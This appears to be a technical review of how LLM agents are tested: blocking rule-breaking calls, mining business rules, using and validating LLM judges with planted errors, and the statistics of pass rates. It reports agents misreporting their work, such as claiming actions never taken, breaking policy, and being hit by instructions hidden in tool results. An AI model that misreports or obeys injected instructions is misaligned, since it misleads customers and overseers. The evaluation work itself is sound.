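| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

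Most failures without blocking were in the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Some of its departures from the expected order were probably harmless, because the tools keep no state and calls that don't depend on each other return the same results in any order.

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models and lowered it for the two that had started highest, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B. It reduced the share of correct answers for five of the seven models, but the average share still rose slightly because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block reduced that share for every model.

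Blocking did much less damage in a test by Xiao and colleagues on customer-service tasks with written procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, blocking raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent didn't carry out from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell only from 91% to 90%. This may be because these rules mostly set conditions for an action, whereas AgentLTL's rules also imposed one order on the whole task. Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when blocking helps and when it hurts.

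Blocking a call can change the rest of the run, whereas scoring a finished trace doesn't affect it. A team that plans to block calls in production should therefore test the agent with blocking turned on. It also needs to know what state an interrupted run leaves in outside systems.

### Where rules come from

Many rules start as sentences in a company's procedures. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail policy that requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. The paper's rule for looking up an order requires that an earlier search by email found a customer and that this customer owns the order.

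Translating a policy into a formula can drop some of its conditions. The example covers only identification by email, so a tester who used it alone would reject an agent that had correctly identified the customer by name and zip code. Under another policy, refunds go to the original payment method or "an existing gift card", but the corresponding rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking that the card already exists. To catch such errors, Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft each formula and translate it back into plain language for a person to review.

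Tool definitions also imply rules. If the refund tool needs a customer number that only find_customer returns, the agent has to call find_customer first, unless the customer can supply the number in the chat.

Rules can also come from past failures. After the $50 refund, the obvious rule is that the refund must equal the amount paid. Rules learned this way need testing on new cases. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in tool results. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Rules learned from the recordings cut it to 1.7%, but they were tested on the same attacks they were learned from, so this result probably overstates how well they would work on new ones.

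### Mining business rules

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) automate much of this work in *AgenTest*. Their software uses a language model to collect rules from an agent's prompt and tool definitions, and to propose others that a business in the agent's field would expect. It then writes each rule as "Given" a situation, "When" the user makes a request, "Then" the agent must or must not do something.

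One policy can produce several such rules. An airline might allow a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. Each condition gives one test in which the agent may cancel. To test a refusal, the tester needs a case where all four conditions fail. If the tester only makes the booking older than 24 hours, a business-class customer can still cancel, and the agent is not wrong to allow it.

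The software produced 551 rules for the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Reviewers judged 88% of the rules correct. They accepted all of those from tool definitions, but only 81% of those inferred from general knowledge of the business. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the instructions and 17 left out a condition.

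Quan and colleagues could build tests for 504 of the rules. They ran them on agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, both weaker than the best models of December 2026, and counted only violations that people confirmed by reading the trace. The agents broke 89 different rules with DeepSeek and 121 with Qwen. Three existing test methods together found 26 broken rules with DeepSeek and 49 with Qwen.

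Even a good rule will reveal few violations if the test is too easy. When the simulated customer just made the request and answered questions, the DeepSeek agents broke only six rules in 504 runs. The other violations came from 1,008 further runs with a more difficult customer who, for example, agreed to a change before the agent had listed the details or narrowly missed a condition.

Of the 89 rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, 45 appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. In one example, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent does so and charges Bob's card. The prompt required the agent to identify the user, but no instruction required it to check that the user owned the reservation. Mining can find such gaps, which the company can then fix by changing the prompt or the tool.

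The method also missed 20 and 25 of the violated rules that the other methods found. Most of these violations occurred in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and then asking for compensation. The agents had followed the same rules when Quan and colleagues tested each one separately.

### Should tests check the steps or only the result?

The main argument for checking steps is that an agent can skip a safeguard and still produce a good result. In about 60% of the runs where Quan and colleagues confirmed a violation, the violation could not be detected from the final database. Either the agent had changed nothing, or a run that followed the rules could have left the same records.

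Counts of hidden violations can exaggerate the problem. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded τ²-bench runs by four older models. Judged by results alone, Claude 3.7 solved 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of business. When a run also had to follow every rule, the figure was 0% for all three types. Almost all of that drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 19–59%. Breaking it probably harms few customers, but other violations look more serious. In 46% of the telecom runs that o4-mini passed, it acted before looking up the customer's data usage. Testers should therefore report serious violations separately from minor ones.

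The opposing argument is that tests requiring a fixed path penalize agents for finding other valid ones. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks because the model may take an unexpected but correct path. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the policy, even though the customer got a better outcome. The airline might prefer that the agent not use the loophole, so whether this was a failure depends on whose interests the test represents.

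In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to check an agent's steps without requiring a fixed path. A language model drafts several plans for a task, and the software keeps only the milestones, and any ordering of them, that most plans share. The agent can reach each milestone in its own way. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark with tools for messages, calendars and contacts, the milestones matched experts' lists fairly well, covering 82% of the tool operations. They covered only 75% of the actions experts had marked as dangerous, so a person should still write the rules for those actions.

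The method also produced wider gaps between the average scores of four DeepSeek and Qwen models than a single score for the whole trace did. This is weak evidence that its scores are more accurate, because a biased measure can also widen the gaps. In a comparison on only 39 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the two methods agreed on the better model in four of six pairs. Neither result shows how often milestones reject a correct run.

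The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. Checks on steps matter most when an action is hard to undo, or when the step protects someone, as with identity checks, consent and permission to see a record. Checks on results work better when there are many good ways to do the task, mistakes do little harm and the result is easy to examine. A coding agent in a sandbox can read files in any order if its final program passes thorough tests, though the tester should still forbid it to edit those tests. The refund agent needs both kinds of check, with strict rules for identity, eligibility and the amount, but freedom in how it gathers information.

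If a tool enforces a rule, tests may not need to check the agent's intermediate actions for it. Quan and colleagues found that 85% of the checks in their simpler tests needed only tool calls and database records, and suggest that the same checks could guard the tools. If the shop's refund tool rejects any order that has not passed an eligibility check, the agent can't repeat the second run at the start of this section. A tool can't as easily check whether the customer agreed to a refund in store credit, because a person or a model has to read the conversation.

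## Using a language model to judge traces, and testing the judge

Suppose the refund agent correctly refunds $40 and then adds to its reply, "A courier will pick up the damaged item tomorrow," though nobody has booked one. The assertions about the refund pass, and a grounding check has nothing to look up because the sentence contains no amount or order number. Code also can't reliably detect a reply that promises an exception the policy doesn't allow. To catch errors like these, testers often use a judge, a language model that reads a trace or a reply and gives a verdict.

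A judge also makes mistakes, so a team should test it before relying on it. One way is to copy correct traces, edit one known mistake (a "planted error") into each copy, and see which traces the judge flags.

### A support desk with planted errors

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with nearly the same tools as the refund agent. For each request, a fixed script found the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, either refunded the authorized amount or passed the case to a human, and then replied. The requests included expired return windows, restocking fees and orders that belonged to someone else. The script always followed the procedure, so nobody had to label its runs by hand. To plant an error, software changed one step in a copy of a run and replayed the copy, so the tool results matched the changed calls.

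This gave 400 traces: 100 clean runs and 50 copies with each of six kinds of error. Mohammadi compared five judges, counting a rule checker that uses no language model:

- The rule checker applied eight rules about matters such as arguments, amounts and eligibility.
- The reply-only judge, Qwen2.5 14B, saw the request and the reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request.
- The step-by-step judge was the same model, but it saw the whole trace and had to check every step.
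- A smaller step-by-step judge used Llama 3.1 8B.
- The voting judge took the majority of three verdicts from the 14B step-by-step judge.

Both language models are far weaker than the best available in December 2026. For three of the judges, the table shows the share of traces each one flagged and, in brackets, a second score that the next part explains. "Outcome" means the refund or escalation, not the text of the reply.

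| Planted error | Reply | Outcome | Rule checker | Reply-only judge | Step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | unchanged | unchanged | 0% | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | unchanged | unchanged | 100% | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | unchanged | changed in half the copies | 100% | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
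| Refunds more than the authorized amount | unchanged | changed | 100% | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | changed | changed | 100% | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | changed | unchanged | 0% | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |
| None (clean runs) | | | 0% | 33% | 0% |

### Why recall misleads

Recall is the share of bad runs that a judge flags. The reply-only judge could not have detected the four errors that left the reply unchanged, because it read the same text as it did for the clean run. Its recall of 34% to 76% on those errors is therefore not evidence of partial success.

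The judge's recall came from flagging correct replies as well as wrong ones. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, but none of 50 clean escalations for reasons such as an expired return window. Mohammadi could plant the two refund errors only in runs where the customer was owed a refund, so the judge scored highest on those two errors.

Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each planted error with the clean run it came from:

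paired discrimination = share of planted errors flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For example, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 invented promises, but also 17 of the 50 clean originals, so its score is 0.50 − 0.34, or 0.16. A judge that flags every error and no originals scores 1, while one that flags both at about the same rate scores about 0, however high that rate is.

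When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the model-serving software, its recall on the same four errors fell to between 20% and 26%, while the paired score stayed at zero. Reporting recall separately by outcome doesn't solve the problem either. The judge's recall was 84% for errors that changed the outcome and 45% for errors that didn't, but the paired scores were only 0.39 and 0.05.

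Recall can be very misleading on its own. The smaller step-by-step judge had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 traces, including every clean run. Its paired score was −0.01. It did identify the right step for 222 of the 297 planted errors it flagged, so it might help someone find a mistake in a run already known to be bad, but it can't distinguish bad runs from clean ones.

### What the better judges missed

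The 14B step-by-step judge flagged all 200 errors that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi had used four sentences for these promises. The judge flagged the one offering a voucher all eight times, but flagged only one of the 42 traces containing the other three.

In one trace, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the trace. The judge rated all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. This result comes from one small model and four sentences, but unsupported promises are among the main things testers need a judge to catch.

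Voting tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The voting judge missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of its three verdicts had flagged the trace. Different models can share mistakes too. In *GAUGE* (2026), the average of four judges ranked the wrong agent higher in 27 of 87 close comparisons, which was no better than the best single judge.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the evidence it was given. When Mohammadi showed the 14B model every step but asked it only about the reply, its paired score on the four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund that was too large or lacked an eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

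The rule checker missed two kinds of error completely, because no rule required the agent to read the policy and none covered the text of the reply. Mohammadi later tried an extra rule that required the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 repeated lookups and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model drove the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. In 25 of the flagged runs the agent escalated the case more than once, and in 17 it escalated without an eligibility check. Some of these departures were probably harmless, since an escalation moves no money.

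### False alarms when bad runs are rare

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's traces contained an error. In live use the share is usually much lower, and false alarms then matter more. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really bad. If 5% of runs are bad, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of good runs it flags, then:

precision = 0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95f)

The step-by-step judge's recall over all six errors was 0.857. With no false alarms, its precision would be 1.00. But the true false-alarm rate could be above zero even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs. A judge that flags 3.6% of clean runs would flag none of 100 about 2.5% of the time, so 3.6% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate.

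At that rate, out of every 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 43 of the 50 bad ones and about 34 of the 950 good ones. Its precision would be about 0.55, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. To lower the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, where precision would be about 0.90, a team would need to test the judge on around 740 good runs with no false alarms.

### Newer and stronger judges

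In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) repeated the paired test on agents that read patient records and order drugs and laboratory tests. The test used 416 planted errors and six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Judges that saw only the final answer had a paired score of about zero and flagged 56% of correct runs. Judges that saw the full trace had an average score of 0.75.

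Much of the gain came from the tool results, which the judges could compare with the agent's statements. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made judges worse at detecting misreported values, such as a laboratory result that differed from the record. Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, with a paired score of 0.45. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

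More capable judges can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the prompt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 120 customer-service runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini that two people labelled. In 11 of them, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of these 11 runs. With the policy in its prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people had judged fully correct.

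A simple code check did better on these cases. It tested whether the database changed if the task called for a change, and stayed the same if it didn't. The check caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct runs. But someone must state in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the check can't detect a refund of the wrong amount.

Asking a judge a broad question can also reverse a comparison between agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave four judges a policy and 1,240 customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had succeeded and followed the policy. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected 79% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as successes. On retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o's actual success rate was 9 points lower.

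Part of the reason was a rule, which also figured in Xiao and colleagues' count, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, though the violation was minor. GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successes and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

Long traces remain difficult to judge. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks. Swapping the instructions turned each competent recording into a failed attempt at the other task. On the harder cases, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones. When it received the whole recording at once, it accepted 56.4% and rejected 80.7%. Qwen 3.6 27B, however, was more accurate without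 the tools.

A judge can also use tools to inspect the files, databases or web pages that the agent worked on. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tool use raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 0.13, to 0.72. The judges with tools were GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models may do better.

### Planted errors and an agent's own errors

A good score on planted errors doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch the mistakes an agent makes on its own. Mohammadi also ran the support agent 60 times with Qwen2.5 14B as its model. The rule checker and a check of the outcome found 13 bad runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in a test on the same software version.

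The agent's replies probably explain the difference. After a planted early stop, the agent told the customer that it was still looking into the matter, which made it obvious that the task was unfinished. In the seven bad runs that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the problem were resolved. The gap is large, although thirteen runs is a small sample and the same model served as agent and judge.

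Planted errors, like the injected errors that Xu and Gao examined, can contain clues that real ones lack. In 75 of Mohammadi's traces, the agent refunded too much but the reply gave the authorized amount, because the reply came from the clean run. When the language model drove the agent, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 refund replies.

### A procedure for building and testing a judge

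1. Use code for whatever code can settle. Rules and judges can also cover for each other. In Ghafouri's study, a rule checker caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. Flagging a run whenever either one objects also combines their false alarms.

2. Ask narrow questions. Instead of asking whether the agent followed the policy, a tester can ask the judge to list every promise in the reply and quote the tool result or policy sentence that supports it. Mohammadi did not test a separate check of this kind, so a team would have to measure how well it works. Judges can do well on some narrow questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people on 91.8% of one agent's runs about whether it had recognized an earlier error.

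3. Make sure that the verdict affects the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose release gate caught none of the 23 defects that people found in 100 conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about order-confirmation or shopping-cart problems in 114. Its scoring form had no category for them, and the gate ignored its scores anyway.

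4. Show the judge the request, the tool calls, the raw results and the reply. Test it with and without the agent's written reasoning.

5. Test it on pairs of clean traces and copies with one planted error, using several wordings for errors in the reply. Ghafouri also included harmless edits, such as putting the fields of a request in a different order, to check that judges weren't reacting to any change at all. The test set should also contain some of the agent's own failures.

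6. Compare its verdicts with human labels on a random sample of real traces. At least two people should label each trace independently, because the labels may be unreliable too. Im's two annotators agreed about policy compliance in only 65% of runs, and in 74% after they had settled on a narrower definition. If people can't agree on the answer, the question needs rewriting.

7. Repeat the tests after any change to the judge, its prompt, the software that serves it, or the agent. Li also tested judges on code patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent. GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted 2% of the failed patches from one configuration and 69% from another, and judges generally accepted more failures from stronger agents. Li then tried to correct each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version. This increased the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage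 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise advises against carrying error rates from one agent to another unless the labelled sample covers the new agent's traces.

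## How many runs to make and when to call a result a pass

Assertions and judges evaluate one run at a time. If the refund agent handles order A173 correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, the team still has to decide whether to release it. To decide, the team needs to estimate how often the agent succeeds and how far off that estimate could be.

### How much a score moves between runs

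Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. All three models are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. The agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Most published scores come from a single pass over the tasks. When each configuration was run ten times, its best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with the same scaffold and settings. If a team changes its prompt and sees a 3-point gain after one pass with each version, the gain may be due to chance.

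At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's results with one scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The setting can also change the agent's ability. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0, so testing only at 0 would have badly underestimated it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a tester makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimates are:

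pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 when b is larger than a. For a whole test set, the tester averages the estimates over the tasks.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten. Every group of five contains a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. In 126 of the groups, all five runs succeed, so the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 0.5. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power is a shortcut that gives 0.59, but it overestimates pass^5 on average. Ten runs are too few for either figure to be precise. One more success would have raised the pass^5 estimate to 1, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.22.

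The shortcut is much less accurate when applied to an average over tasks of different difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, so the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 0.35⁵, or about 0.005. The true pass^5 is 0.75 × 0.2⁵ + 0.25 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.082, which is 16 times as high and comes almost entirely from the easy tasks. Using the average also overestimates pass@5, giving 0.88 instead of 0.75.

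Real results show the difference just as clearly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.53%, far above the 0.03% given by 0.665²⁰. It evidently solved many tasks nearly every time and failed many others repeatedly. Kimi-K3's average success rate was only 9 points lower, at 57.37%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. These pass^20 figures seem to come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still counts for 0.36. Even for one task, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, this calculation is valid only if the runs are independent.

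pass@k suits work where a failed attempt costs little and something can pick out the good one. A coding agent can write five patches in a sandbox and keep the one that passes the tests. For the refund agent, a high pass@5 is little comfort, because the four other attempts might each move money. The plain success rate, pass@1, gives the share of customers who get the right result the first time. pass^k suits a request that comes up again and again and has to go right each time. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k also shows that the agent can do the work but doesn't do it dependably. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%.

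### From a pass rate to a verdict

A pass rate needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With an observed rate p from n runs, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, uses this interval to reach one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided. The table adapts an example from the paper, with a required rate of 85%.

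| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | undecided |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | undecided |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 68.6% to 80.5% | fail |

Ordinary test suites have no category for an undecided result, so a team has to decide how to handle one. Bhardwaj sends it to a person, who can order more runs or accept the risk.

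A perfect record also has an interval. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the agent may still fail about 3% of the time, and after ten such runs about 26%. (The corresponding 3.6% for the judge with no false alarms in 100 runs came from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end.)

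Comparing two versions takes more runs than most people expect. To detect a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. A fall from 90% to 80% needs 197 runs per version. A fall to 70% needs only 59, while a fall to 85% needs 683. With 20 runs per version, a team would detect the fall to 80% only about one time in seven.

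An unreliable judge increases the number of runs needed. If it passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, the fall in the true pass rate from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 87.5% to 80%, and detecting it takes about 376 runs per version.

Detecting small differences on a large benchmark takes even more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes over the 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per agent, and that a 1-point gain takes 36 passes.

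### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

Ten runs of order A173 show how well the agent handles order A173. They say almost nothing about a customer whose return window has closed. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a tester draws M tasks at random and makes N runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is:

(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

Here p is the agent's true success rate on a task and τ² is the variance of that rate between tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the term that contains N.

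In their example of easy and hard tasks, τ² is 0.0675 and p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both kinds. A team that can afford 100 runs could spend them in several ways:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 26.3 points |

Even unlimited runs of the same ten tasks would leave an error of 8.2 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work. If the team wrote 100 variations of "my order arrived damaged", it has far fewer than 100 independent tasks, and no number of runs will make up for the kinds of request it left out.

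Repeated runs are more useful for checking whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same test set. The tester can compare the versions task by task, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by counting each task's successes under both settings and ranking the non-zero differences by size. If the old version passed a task 9 times in 10 and the new one passes it 4 times in 10, the difference is −5. A statistical test then checks whether the decreases outweigh the increases. The study also sorts tasks into those the agent always, sometimes and never solves. If a task drops from "always" to "sometimes", its traces are worth checking even if the average success rate has barely changed.

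### Stopping early

When an agent is clearly good or clearly bad, a team shouldn't need all 200 runs to find out. But the team can't run an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first significant result. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, and the overall false alarm rate rises well above 5%.

Sequential tests account for checking the results repeatedly as runs come in. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents. It keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, for example that the agent succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of passing one that has fallen to 80%, the agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails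 when it reaches 2.89. One failure cancels about six successes. From the start of the test, twenty successes in a row are enough to pass and five failures in a row are enough to fail.

If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test needs 53 or 54 runs on average, compared with about 102 for a fixed-size test with the same error limits. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the agent at 80%, but his formula gives 53. The test takes longest, about 80 runs on average, when the true rate is near the middle of that range. It compares the agent with a fixed target, so it needs no runs of the old version. But if the target is estimated from a few old runs, that estimate's error still affects the result.

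Other methods relax some of these conditions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, a measure of evidence that limits false alarms whatever rule the tester uses to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends the test once a Bayesian estimate is precise enough, but it requires test items to be run in random order. If a team runs its easy cases first, the test may end before it reaches the hard ones. The result can also be invalid if the model changes during the test.

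### What AgentAssay's savings rest on

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, that comparing "behavioural fingerprints" detected 86% of changes while pass/fail testing detected none, and that the full system saved 100% of the cost. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that describes a trace, such as how often the agent used each tool and how much the run cost. The experiment covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4-Maverick on shopping, customer-support and coding scenarios. The baseline was a fixed test of 100 runs.

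None of these figures measures how well the system detects an agent that has become worse, because every run passed and nobody had introduced a fault. The sequential test added the same amount to its score each time and always stopped at run 22, so the 78% is the saving for an agent that never fails. Pass/fail testing scored zero because there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. With no known change to find, the 86% could include harmless variation and false alarms. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

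The 100% saving comes from analysing stored traces instead of making new runs. This works for checking old runs against a new rule, but not for testing a new version of the agent, which has no stored traces yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires fresh runs of the new version.

The statistical guarantees assume that runs are independent and that the success rate stays constant. A provider that caches responses may return the same answer several times, so 50 runs would contain much less information than 50 independent ones. A provider may also update the model partway through a test, which could change the success rate. Bhardwaj recommends randomizing the order of runs, varying seeds and finishing each test quickly.

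AgentAssay's guarantee for comparing versions also has a gap. It reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the team's chosen minimum. If the minimum and the true fall are both 10 points, the observed fall will be smaller than that by chance about half the time. The system will therefore detect the regression at most about half the time, although the theorem promises 90% with the experiment's settings. A team that wants to catch 10-point falls would need to set the minimum lower, perhaps at 5. AgentAssay's release gate also stops runs early and then applies an ordinary significance test, which assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance.

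A suite with many scenarios also needs a correction for the number of tests. With 50 independent scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the overall false-alarm rate to 5% by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario. Each scenario then needs more runs to detect the same fall.

### Twelve measures of reliability

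A pass rate leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
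| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each type of action about equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Edit distance between the runs' sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after format changes, such as renamed fields |
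| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | Squared gap between stated confidence and the result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken constraint |
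| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models were still sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Recent models broke fewer safety constraints, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

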